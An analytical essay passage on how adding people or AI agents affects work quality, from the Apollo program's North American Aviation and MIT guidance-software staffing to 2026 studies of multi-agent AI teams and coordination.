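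General Electric also had a quality group of one supervisor, nine engineers and two clerks at Kennedy Space Center from February 1966. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967), the record of a hearing with North American's managers, the group reviewed defect reports every day but did not inspect hardware. It could therefore find patterns only in defects that inspectors had already recorded, and would not catch a fault they had all missed.

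The inspectors came from both NASA and the companies. NASA had quality staff at headquarters, at each center and at every major manufacturer's plant. Before a technician at Kennedy could install a piece of equipment in the command module, one inspector from NASA and one from the company had to approve, and both checked the area again afterward.

Contracts and specifications set out what inspectors had to check. After an early design review, NASA added the agreed spacecraft specification to the contract. NASA and North American also agreed on detailed requirements for soldering wires, and the company gave its workers a manual with photographs of good and bad joints. Its factory instructions listed the steps in each job, the points where inspectors had to look and, for critical work, the training a worker needed. This resembled the way Tennessee Eastman had broken down jobs at Oak Ridge. But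 the description comes from a North American vice president defending the company after the fire, so it is better evidence that the rules existed than that people followed them.

### How a design change won approval

Under configuration control, nobody may change a design until a named authority has reviewed and recorded the change. *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems*, part of the investigation of the Apollo 13 accident, describes how the system worked by about 1970.

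The spacecraft carried oxygen in tanks from Beech Aircraft, one of North American's subcontractors. Each tank had a heater, with switches to cut the power if the tank became too warm. If Beech wanted to use a switch that could handle a higher voltage, its own control board would review the idea first. Beech could approve minor changes itself, but this one would affect the specification and possibly safety, so it would have to go to North American.

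A board under North American's program manager would decide whether to submit the request to NASA. If the board submitted it, a panel under the NASA manager for that spacecraft would normally decide. A higher board, under the manager of the whole Apollo spacecraft program, would decide instead if the new switch affected equipment that another panel controlled, changed the spacecraft's mass, delayed a delivery or added more than $300,000 to the contract.

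After approval, Beech would build tanks with the new switch. A contractor's engineer and the responsible NASA manager would later sign statements that the system was ready. The statements would go in one of the 44 sets of documents covering each spacecraft's systems. Further reviews before shipment and launch would focus on any changes made since then.

The process was slow, but it gave people who worked on connected equipment a chance to object. During final testing, NASA's office at the factory could use a faster process for small changes needed to make a single spacecraft work, approving them and reporting them within 24 hours.

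### The Phillips review

By late 1965, North American was behind schedule and over budget on both the command and service modules, which would take astronauts to lunar orbit and back, and the S-II, the Saturn V's second stage. Mueller asked Phillips to find out why, and a team of officials who knew the projects well spent two weeks at the company.

The *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965) described delays throughout both projects. North American had rescheduled one S-II test article five times, delaying it by more than a year in total, and its cost estimate for ten stages had more than tripled. The first spacecraft meant for a crew was also more than a year behind, even though NASA had canceled seven other test and flight spacecraft.

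Phillips concluded that the work of the company's space division could be "done better, with fewer people". Departments set their own schedules and budgets, and the two program managers directly controlled less than half of the labor on their projects. When work fell behind, the division changed the plan to match. Phillips thought this arrangement encouraged people to invent work that the program did not need.

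He also criticized the workmanship. Inspectors rejected many parts, and NASA's inspectors kept finding defects that the company's own had missed. This is fairly direct evidence of weak inspection but weaker evidence of unskilled workers, because the engineering department was issuing late, incomplete and incorrect drawings, and even a technician who followed a wrong drawing perfectly would have to redo the work. The engineers were also not following the agreed configuration control procedures. Mueller complained that one S-II stage had left the factory with about 21,000 hours of work still to do, and that the figure had since passed 50,000.

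Mueller wrote to J. Leland Atwood, North American's president, questioning the competence of individuals, mainly those "in the upper echelons". Neither he nor Phillips blamed recent recruits. Both wrote as dissatisfied customers. North American later argued that NASA's changing requirements had caused many of the problems, and Atwood told the Senate Committee that "a rapid buildup in manpower" had made it harder for the company to use its abilities efficiently.

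The company gave its program managers more authority and replaced several senior people. The number of late engineering documents for the improved spacecraft had risen from 120 in September 1965 to 285 in December. It fell to 20 by the beginning of February. These are the company's own figures, but such a fast drop is hard to explain by better recruits or long retraining, which suggests that much of the delay came from how managers had organized the engineers. Phillips's team returned in April and was generally satisfied with the progress.

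### What the fire investigation found

North American had started building spacecraft 012 in August 1964 and completed its basic structure in September 1965, according to the Apollo 204 Review Board, which NASA set up after the fire. The spacecraft was therefore in the factory when Phillips's team visited. It reached Kennedy in August 1966.

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were inside their Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad, rehearsing a countdown with no fuel in the rocket. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out, and the rising pressure held the inner hatch shut because it opened inward. The cabin wall burst about 15 seconds after the crew first reported the fire. Toxic gases killed all three men.

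The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* identifies an electrical arc near the cabin floor as the most probable source of the fire, although the investigators could not confirm it. Six of the Board's eight members worked for NASA, but they criticized the agency as well as the company.

Some of the findings concern workers' skill. The Board criticized the manufacture, installation and repair of the wiring, and a bad piece of wiring may well have started the fire. The Board also reported that coolant often leaked from soldered joints. Investigators found a wrench socket left in the spacecraft, which inspectors should have noticed. Time's *Space Blind Spot* reports that investigators also dismantled an undamaged spacecraft and found more than 2,000 defects. Hundreds were as minor as flecks of paint, but others included exposed conductors and badly fitted electrical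 connections. Robert Seamans, NASA's deputy administrator, said that North American had not properly trained or supervised its workers, or inspected their work.

Better workmanship would have made an arc less likely, but an arc was deadly because of the spacecraft's design. The spacecraft had about 20 miles of wire, and North American's program manager, Dale Myers, told the Senate Committee that some spacecraft would probably have another arc at some time. The cabin contained a lot of material that burned easily in oxygen, and it had no fire protection. The crew had no quick way out, because the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open even in normal conditions. NASA had considered a faster hatch but reasonably feared that it might open by accident in space.

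North American had tested the cabin materials for fire risk. Its engineers chose 178 samples to represent about 1,800 organic materials, exposed them to sparks in pure oxygen, and rejected 22 along with others of the same chemical types. But they tested the materials one at a time, so the tests did not show how a fire could spread from one material to another in the cabin. Neither the company nor NASA fully understood this risk.

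The spacecraft was also unfinished when North American delivered it. Workers had not yet carried out 113 significant engineering orders, which are instructions to change the design or the hardware. The company then issued 623 more before the fire, or roughly four a day. The configuration records did not yet include 22 of the latest ones. On the evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure. The Board concluded that the revisions did not contribute to the accident but left people too little time to learn the procedure.

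The most serious management failure was that nobody had classed the test as hazardous. The official criteria covered dangers such as fuel, explosives and high-pressure tanks. Under them, 54 of the 104 test outlines for spacecraft 012 counted as hazardous, but not the one for this rehearsal. According to *Moonport*, Kennedy therefore did not take its usual precautions for a hazardous test. No emergency crews were standing by, and the nearby breathing equipment could not cope with thick smoke.

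The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) notes that NASA had paid for research into fires in oxygen. Yet hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, failed to recognize the danger. The committee's only explanation was that years of safe tests in pure oxygen had made them complacent. This was a correlated error, in which many people made the same mistake because they reasoned alike. More inspectors using the same criteria would not have helped.

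### Corrections and later flights

NASA and North American changed the design, the factory work and the management at the same time. They removed or isolated as much flammable material as they could, and tested full-size cabins by trying to ignite them. The Senate committee considered control of materials the most important improvement. North American designed a hatch that opened outward in under five seconds. NASA later replaced the pure oxygen used in the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen.

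In the factory, North American added mandatory wiring inspections and covered exposed wires and tubes with metal. It put a manager and team in charge of each spacecraft from manufacture to launch. Workers shaped bundles of wire on three-dimensional frames before installing them, a method the company had adopted for its improved spacecraft before the fire. It had also begun to require more workers to prove their skills on the job as well as in formal training.

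Atwood appointed William Bergen, formerly of the Martin Company, to run the space division. NASA classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, required emergency training for support staff and created a safety office outside the Apollo program's chain of command. It also froze the command module's design, which gave the factory more stable drawings. By May 1967 NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost had risen by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because the program would take longer.

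The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, and astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972 without another cabin fire. These flights show that North American could build spacecraft that worked, but they do not show which of the many corrections were responsible for the improvement.

Apollo 13 exposed a gap in the controls. Beech's original oxygen tanks used switches designed for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. In February 1965 North American changed the specification so that ground crews could run the heaters at 65 volts and pressurize the tanks faster. Beech did not ask its supplier for a different switch. The original switch could carry the higher voltage while closed but could not open safely at that voltage.

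*Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems* reports that neither company noticed, despite two design reviews in 1965, another in March 1966 and an inspection of the first finished tanks that November. The switches did not have to open at 65 volts until March 1970, when Kennedy staff ran the heaters for an unusually long time to empty an Apollo 13 tank. The switches failed and the tank overheated. It ruptured in flight the following month, but the crew returned safely.

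The mismatch dated from before the fire, but the stricter reviews that followed did not catch it. Configuration control worked best when somebody proposed a change, and in this case nobody had proposed the change that was needed. Nothing suggests that the workers who made the switches did poor work, since they built what Beech ordered.

### Diluted skill or poor direction

One explanation for North American's problems is that it grew too quickly and hired workers who were less able or not ready for the job. Atwood's remark about the buildup, the defective wiring and Seamans's criticism of training all fit this view. But the Board worried that readers would take its list of defects as an indictment of the entire program, and investigators looking for faults do not get a fair picture of the average worker. Even so, some of the wiring was clearly below the standard a spacecraft needed.

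More of the evidence fits the other explanation, that the company had enough able people but managed them and checked their work badly. Even skilled workers can produce defective work from late and incorrect drawings, and experienced engineers and managers made the most dangerous choices about oxygen, materials and test safety. NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had not led to the fire. Two senators replied that a connection remained possible, because spacecraft 012 had been in the factory during his review and nobody knew exactly what had ignited the fire.

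The two explanations also overlap, because rapid growth can leave too few good supervisors even if every recruit is competent. Phillips thought the factory's overtime shifts in particular needed stronger and more knowledgeable supervision.

Later staffing figures do not establish Phillips's claim that fewer people would do better. The space division shrank by 23 percent, from 34,300 employees in April 1966 to 26,300 in May 1967. Over roughly the same period, North American reported a 10 percent rise in the effectiveness of its manufacturing workforce. If that gain applied to the whole division, its total output still fell by about 16 percent. The busiest part of the program was over, so the smaller workforce probably had less to do.

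Overall defect rates cannot settle the question. If experienced technicians make two bad joints per thousand and recent recruits make six, a department where each group makes half the joints would average four per thousand. The average would also be four if recruits were as good as experienced workers but late drawings doubled everyone's error rate from two.

A better test would compare new and experienced workers doing the same job from the same drawings. If skill was the problem, the recruits would make more mistakes even when the drawings were stable. Both groups would do worse when drawings changed or supervisors had too many people to watch if the problem was direction. North American had some of the necessary data, because its computers analyzed inspection results by department every week. Phillips and the Board did not separate defects by workers' experience in their main findings.

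It would also help to know whom the company let go after April 1966. If it dismissed mostly recent recruits and defects then fell, that would support the first explanation, but only if the remaining employees were doing similar work. A comparison with Grumman, which built the lunar module under the same NASA program office, would also be useful.

Any such comparison would need a constant standard of inspection. After the fire, NASA and North American introduced a measurable rule for wire bundles in place of a general instruction to keep them tight. On a two-inch bundle, for example, workers had to place ties four inches apart, plus or minus half an inch. General Electric's quality group listed 1,300 discrepancies on a later spacecraft, and Myers told the Senate Committee that some of them came from the new rule. Inspectors would have accepted that wiring before the fire.

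## Apollo's guidance software: adding programmers at MIT

North American's technicians had drawings to work from, though some were late or wrong, while the programmers who joined the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory often had to help invent what they were building. In August 1961 NASA gave the laboratory (later the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory) the contract for Apollo's guidance and navigation system without inviting other bids. The command module and the lunar module carried the same kind of computer but ran different programs.

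Rankin's master's thesis, *A Model of the Cost of Software Development* (1972), draws on the laboratory's accounts and puts the cost of the software at about $45 million up to the first landing and $57 million by January 1971. Those totals cover working out the equations and building simulators as well as writing the programs.

### Fitting a program into the computer

The computer's memory held 38,912 words of 15 binary digits each, and all but 2,048 of them were permanent. Raytheon made the permanent memory by weaving wires in a pattern that recorded the program, so people called a finished program a rope. According to BSSw's *Celebrating Apollo's 50th Anniversary*, MIT had to release each one about four months before launch. Weaving took two months, and installation, testing and crew rehearsals took two more. Correcting the permanent part of a program after weaving meant making new memory.

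The 2,048 changeable words caused a different problem because programs had to share them. Rankin found that each location served six or seven different variables on average. If a navigation program stored an angle where an engine program had left a time, the engine program would go wrong even though both programs were correct on their own. Johnson and Giller (1971), in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*, the laboratory's own history of the software, admitted that MIT had badly underestimated how much testing the software would need. MIT eventually made one engineer responsible for preventing these conflicts.

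The programs also had to run in real time. The computer read its instruments and steered the spacecraft while the astronauts typed commands, so it gave each job a priority and postponed less urgent ones. Programmers could write common calculations in a compact language that saved memory but ran slowly, so they avoided it where timing was critical. A programmer working on one part of the flight therefore had to consider how much memory and time everyone else's programs needed.

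### Who the added programmers were

At first nobody at the laboratory worked only as a programmer. Its managers believed that a good engineer could learn programming more easily than a programmer could learn engineering, so the people who worked out the equations also wrote the code. Johnson and Giller explained that this became impossible as the staff grew, because too few people were good at both.

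Richard Battin, who was in charge of Apollo's guidance software, recalled in *Some Funny Things Happened on the Way to the Moon* that the MIT laboratory couldn't seem to get engineers. When he told his wife about his job, she asked him not to mention it to their friends.

From 1961 to 1965, most of the laboratory's Apollo staff worked on hardware. Hardware work tapered off in 1966, while MIT was developing at least five flight programs at once, and in November of that year software became the larger task. Much of the growth in staff was over by the time six programs overlapped in 1967. According to *Day Five*, a popular online history, the software staff doubled and then stayed above 350 for most of 1968. I-Connect007's *Behind the Scenes of the Apollo Mission at MIT* gives a peak of about 1,700 people, including those working on hardware.

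Many of the added people were contractors employed by other companies. MIT could get them almost immediately, and when the work ran out, it would not have to lay off its own staff, who were used to long-term jobs. The contractors worked in the laboratory's offices on everything from design to testing, except direct administration. Rankin wrote that they had become indistinguishable from regular employees except on paper.

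As the staff grew, the work became more specialized. Analysts increasingly wrote specifications for programmers to implement, although a small team for one phase of the mission might include both. A newcomer could therefore start with narrower knowledge than the first engineers had needed.

Rankin described the programmers as highly competent, well-educated scientists and engineers. He relied on the laboratory's managers for help and data, and did not rate early and late recruits separately. His description suggests that MIT kept finding capable people, but it rests mostly on credentials, and he could easily have missed a moderate decline in quality among later recruits.

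### The crisis of 1966

Some of MIT's difficulties began with decisions made elsewhere. NASA did not choose how its astronauts would reach the Moon until July 1962, so before then the programmers did not know what kind of mission to plan for. Around the end of 1964, NASA also made MIT responsible for the spacecraft's autopilot, which Honeywell had been developing as a separate system. At about the same time, MIT redesigned the computer to give it more memory and so had to write programs for both the old and new versions.

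The laboratory's informal habits made the delays worse. Johnson and Giller described managers who could not list all the tasks in advance or tell which ones would hold up the rest. Programmers with early deadlines tended to work toward the final deadline instead. News of delays also spread slowly, because each person who heard about one checked whether it was as bad as it sounded before passing it on.

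Programmers needed accurate data on the spacecraft, such as how its engines behaved, but the manufacturers' engineers were reluctant to release figures that might still change. MIT's staff got the latest figures by telephoning people they knew at the companies. This took a lot of time, and the figures often had no official confirmation.

The added programmers also needed more computer time to test their work. A powerful IBM machine arrived in October 1966, but the laboratory could not use it fully for simulations until September 1967, after much of the new staff had arrived.

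NASA paid little attention to the software until George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, visited. Battin recalled in Universe Today's *The Story of the Apollo Guidance Computer, Part 3* that the software then suddenly became a leading concern. In 1966 Bill Tindall, a Houston engineer who had helped plan the Gemini missions, took charge of MIT's software for NASA and began visiting weekly. The introduction to NASA's collection of his memos credits George Low with appointing him, while *Day Five* credits Christopher Kraft. Kraft is more likely, because Low did not take over the Apollo spacecraft program until 1967.

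The programs had outgrown the permanent memory, so on May 13, 1966, MIT and NASA held the first of three "Black Friday" meetings to remove nonessential routines. The other two followed in January and August 1967. Johnson and Giller remembered the meetings as emotional because people disagreed about what was essential, but the cuts left enough room for the remaining routines.

In May 1967 Tindall wrote in a memo that MIT would no longer declare a program complete to meet a schedule and leave its users to work around the errors. That year he also took charge of meetings on how crews and controllers would use the guidance system. The meetings brought astronauts, flight controllers, programmers and hardware specialists together with officials who could settle questions there.

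Ed Copps of MIT, whom Tindall supervised, later called him "one of the really giant figures" of Apollo in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Bill Tindall and Conflicts within Apollo* (2002). But Tindall did not make the schedules reliable. A March 1971 presentation, preserved by the NASA Office of Logic Design, still listed software schedules as hard to predict and overruns as common.

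### Specifications, tests and release

MIT wrote a specification for each program, which NASA had to approve. The specification for the computer's first flight, in August 1966, fitted in one small volume. Later specifications ran to six volumes and also served as guides for testing and crew training. A NASA board approved changes, and a board of MIT's software directors checked that the programmers carried them out. NASA also used this process, called configuration control, for hardware.

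A committee with members from NASA, MIT and Bellcomm recommended a sequence of reviews for new programs. Wilson, Kayton and colleagues wanted NASA to approve the specification and equations first. MIT's programmers would then write and test each part separately, combine the parts, and run them in the order of the mission. A second review would freeze the program. MIT would then test it again, while NASA arranged independent tests. Once NASA accepted the program, Raytheon could start making the memory. A final review would certify the software for flight.

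Independent tests could catch a mistake that MIT's programmers had made in both the program and their own tests of it. Every test relied on a simulated spacecraft, and the committee also wanted all the simulators to match one master model. That would make their results comparable, but one wrong number in the model could mislead everyone.

Rankin estimated that, excluding computer time, coding cost $48.92 for each new word and testing cost $13.43 for every word in the program, new or old. At those rates, changing 1,000 words in a full memory would cost about $49,000 in coding and $523,000 in testing. MIT had to retest the whole program because even a minor change could upset the memory or timing of another part. Computers accounted for about 45 percent of all software costs up to the first landing, roughly three times as much as coding.

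### Errors that reached flight

Apollo's guidance software and its data caused trouble in flight. David Scott, who used the guidance computer on two missions, said that the astronauts never had a failure, which may well be true of the hardware.

On Apollo 5, an unmanned test of the lunar module in January 1968, the computer shut down the descent engine because thrust was building up too slowly. The programmer Don Eyles explained in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* that MIT could easily have made the computer wait longer before checking the engine, but nobody had told the programmers that it needed to. Controllers turned the computer off and achieved the main objectives from the ground. The program had worked as written, but its wait time was wrong for that flight, an error one would expect when engineers exchange data by telephone.

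During the Apollo 11 landing, unwanted signals from a radar overloaded the computer. The signals took up exactly 15 percent of its time, according to *Hugh Blair-Smith's Annotations to Eldon Hall's Journey to the Moon*. The computer restarted several times and dropped less important work, but it kept guiding the spacecraft, as its programmers had intended.

Both problems arose in how the software interacted with other equipment, and more skilled programmers would probably not have prevented either one. But two incidents are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Rankin mentions that MIT's staff had to help during several missions. He measured output by the number of words released, including any that were wrong. A count of the mistakes found at each stage of testing, grouped by how long the programmers who made them had worked at MIT, would be much better evidence about the later recruits.

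### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop and teach the newcomers, some tasks cannot be divided, and more people have to keep one another informed.

The last of these grows faster than the staff. Each of *n* people can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and counting every pair only once gives

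n(n − 1)/2

A group of ten people has 45 possible pairs, and a group of 100 has 4,950. If MIT's software staff doubled from 175 to 350, the number of possible pairs rose about fourfold, from 15,225 to 61,075.

Most of those pairs never needed to talk. In the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Different Programming Styles* (2001), Margaret Hamilton, who led work on the onboard software, remembered perhaps four or five programmers in each area. Her colleague Fred Martin thought someone working on navigation probably had little contact with the people working on powered flight. As a rough illustration, 350 people in 70 groups of five would have 700 pairs inside the groups. If one person from each group talked to one person from every other group, that would add 2,415 pairs, for a total of 3,115, or about 5 percent of the number without groups. The shared memory limited how far MIT could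 separate its programmers, so it needed someone to look for conflicts between their programs.

Rankin's accounts offer a partial test of whether communication and training took up more and more of the programmers' time as the staff grew. If they did, the cost of coding each new word should have risen. Yet a constant $48.92 per word fitted the cumulative coding costs reasonably well for the whole project, even though he did not adjust for inflation. Management and documentation together made up only about a tenth of the total up to the first landing. Some coordination must be included in the other categories, because a programmer's time in meetings could count as coding. Later changes may also have been easier to write than the original programs, offsetting some loss of efficiency.

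Cost per word is also a poor guide to whether extra staff made the software later, the subject of Brooks's law. Johnson and Giller made a point similar to Brooks's when they wrote that a few tasks set the pace for the whole program, since people working on other tasks could not speed it up. But MIT was developing several programs at once, so newcomers could work on one without necessarily slowing another. Testing, one of the areas where MIT most needed contract staff, was also easier to divide than the design of a single program.

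MIT delivered the software, and a crew landed on the Moon with it in July 1969. By then NASA had removed routines from the programs, Tindall had changed how people made decisions, and the laboratory had much more computing power. The fire had also delayed the first crewed flight from early 1967 to October 1968, which gave the new programmers more than a year and a half to learn their work. Nobody can tell from this record whether adding them would have helped or hurt if NASA had kept its original schedule.

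## Teams of AI agents: what happens to quality as numbers grow

Nobody can measure what the added programmers contributed to Apollo's software, because MIT could not write it a second time with a smaller staff. Researchers can make that comparison with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as code and search. Researchers can give the same task to one agent and then to a hundred copies of it. The copies are equally able, so if a large team produces less per member than a small one, weaker recruits cannot be the reason.

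Copies of the same AI model are equally capable, but their capability may not be high. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 judged the model far from able to replace the company's own research scientists and engineers. A thousand copies of such a model would all share its weaknesses.

### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, a team of AI agents proved that the equations do allow this, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

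OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

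People made several of the important decisions. OpenAI's staff had some groups try to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth and others that it can break down. They also set easier problems, including a similar question about a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier-Stokes was the most promising of the hard problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new solution to work from. Later they used an OpenAI coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to other groups, including the one that succeeded. Oppenheimer made a similar choice when he moved people to implosion in August 1944, but he had to find leaders for the new groups, while OpenAI's staff mainly had to write new instructions.

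The agents sent 2.7 million messages about Navier-Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Split equally among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages each, or one about every 20 minutes, with about 48,000 tokens written for each message. These averages are rough, because the number of agents changed during the work and the totals include groups that failed, but they suggest that an agent spent most of its effort on its own part of the problem.

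The task also suited a large team because it needed only one correct proof, and a computer could check each attempt. Thousands of failed attempts cost money but did not make the successful one any worse. In a spacecraft, by contrast, one bad wire can ruin everyone else's good work.

The proof does not show that the team had to be so large, because OpenAI described no attempt at the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents and switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites an interview from that September in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination and the rest to the ability of single agents to keep working on long problems. His figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, though he was well placed to make it.

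### What each extra agent adds

Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research varied the size of a team of agents in *Agensh* (2026). They gave the agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without the internet, then tested how much of the original behavior the new versions reproduced. Every agent used the same model and instructions, and none was in charge. Each announced a piece of work, did it, checked it, added it to the shared code and chose another.

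The largest test used pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Going from 1 agent to 128 means doubling the team seven times, and going from 128 to 1,024 means three more doublings.

| Agents | Tests passed | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.89% | | |
| 128 | 50.94% | 17.05 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,024 | 55.06% | 4.12 points | 1.4 points |

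The decline is much steeper when measured per agent. The first 127 added agents raised the score by an average of 0.13 points each, and the next 896 by less than 0.005 points each, about one twenty-ninth as much. The agents may have run out of separate tasks, spent more time avoiding one another, or been left with the hardest tests. The scores alone don't show which of these happened. A manager who saw such figures for a human workforce would probably suspect that the later recruits were less able. Pandoc was the smallest of the five programs in the study, with about 104,000 lines of code against 2.8 million for the largest, so a bigger program might have kept a thousand agents usefully busy for longer.

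The gains did not always shrink steadily, either. Averaged over all five programs, the share of tests passed was 19.31 percent with 1 agent, 20.68 with 8, 26.52 with 32 and 28.78 with 128. Each doubling added about 0.5 percentage points between 1 and 8 agents, 2.9 between 8 and 32, and 1.1 between 32 and 128.

A six-hour limit favors large teams, because 1,024 agents can do 6,144 agent-hours of work in the time that one agent does six. On pandoc, larger teams passed 30 percent of the tests sooner but used more agent-hours to get there. Zhan and colleagues found that 128 agents had reached that level by the half-hour check, using up to 64 agent-hours. A team of 32 reached it by the one-hour check, using up to 32 agent-hours, and a team of 8 by the 90-minute check, using up to 12. A single agent did not reach 30 percent within two hours but was above it at six, so it needed no more than 6 agent-hours.

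A fairer test of teamwork lets a single agent do as much work as the team. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in small organizations, in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the full organization scored 39.0 percent, against 23.8 percent for the same model working alone. But when a single agent could write as many tokens as an organization, it achieved about four-fifths of the organization's average gain across the benchmarks. Eight agents working separately, with a final step to select one answer, scored about as well as the organization.

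The organization's clearest advantage was speed. The researchers estimate that it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. Most of the apparent benefit of teamwork therefore came from doing more work, which the team could do in parallel.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell systems in which a lead agent can start other agents, give each one part of a task and assemble the results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents on a software benchmark, using one model from each company at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. Vals AI points out that a customer could instead pay for a single agent to reason for longer, which is closer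 to hiring a better worker than to hiring more workers.

Teams have done better where a task consists of many separate searches. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system that outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal research test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. The advantage was much smaller on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, where Anthropic reported that the later model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73 percent as a single agent and 86.57 percent as a team. The two tests are not directly comparable, but a team has little room to improve on a single agent that already answers five in six questions correctly.

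### Finding software flaws and building a game

How much the agents depend on one another makes a large difference, as two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code.

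The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore found nearly 13 times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens. But about half of their flaws were outside the main code, and the independent agents had been told to search the main code. For flaws in the main code, both methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of choosing where to search.

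Anthropic called the methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. But those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found, so their search would have added just nine flaws to the team's results. The model also mattered, as a coordinating team running the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

An agent that misses a flaw does not spoil other agents' work. To study a task where agents do depend on one another, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. To change the shared code, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the program.

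The share of pull requests that made it into the game fell as teams grew, most steeply for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and much shared work. MIT's programmers could not separate their work so completely because they shared the computer's memory.

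All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for human players, and their controls were nearly impossible to understand. A high merge rate showed that the agents had stopped interfering with one another's work, but it was a poor measure of whether the games were worth playing.

Agents can also fail to combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, and the facts favoring the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running the most capable model, Mythos 5, voted for the right option about 85 percent of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. Adding more agents of the same kind would not fix this, because the groups already had all the information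 they needed.

### Appointing a coordinator

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied on hierarchy, with a few people setting and checking the work of many. The evidence is mixed on whether teams of AI agents need hierarchy too.

The case for control comes partly from a December 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. As Imas and colleagues summarize it, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks whose steps had to happen in order. Groups without coordination also amplified early errors by up to 17.2 times. Something can be lost each time one agent hands work to another. If an agent misunderstands one handoff in 20, a plan with ten handoffs stays intact only about 60 percent of the time. A single agent doing the whole plan has no handoffs, while a coordinator can catch some mistakes before other agents build on them.

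In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues for letting agents organize themselves. She tested several ways of organizing them on business and technical problems, such as planning a change to a company's security systems. A separate AI model graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. The scores ran from 0.25 to 1. The table gives the results of a pilot with eight agents.

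| Arrangement | How the agents divided the work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | They took turns, and each one saw the finished work of those before it and chose its own role | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigned roles to the rest, who then worked at the same time | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | All announced the roles they intended to take, then made a final choice | 0.510 |
| Shared | All chose at the same time, using a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

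Agents that took turns also beat a coordinator's team in larger tests with three models. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents that took turns scored 0.875 and the coordinator's team scored 0.767, equivalent to averages of 3.5 and about 3.1 on the grading model's four-point scale.

The title of Dochkina's paper overstates these results. Teams with a coordinator did clearly better than the two kinds of team with the most freedom, and in the best arrangement the agents still worked in a fixed order. Taking turns also lets each agent correct or build on finished work, which the members of the coordinator's team could not do. The gain may therefore have come from seeing earlier results. If so, a coordinator that passed them on might do as well. Taking turns is slow, too. Sixteen agents need 16 consecutive steps, while a coordinator's team needs two. Under a deadline like the one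 in the pandoc test, that difference could easily reverse the ranking.

Dochkina tested two models with and without fixed roles, and only the stronger one did better when its agents chose their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when its agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5, the weaker model, scored 0.519 when its agents chose and 0.574 with fixed roles. The differences are modest, but they fit the experience at Oak Ridge, where fixed procedures worked well for newly trained operators.

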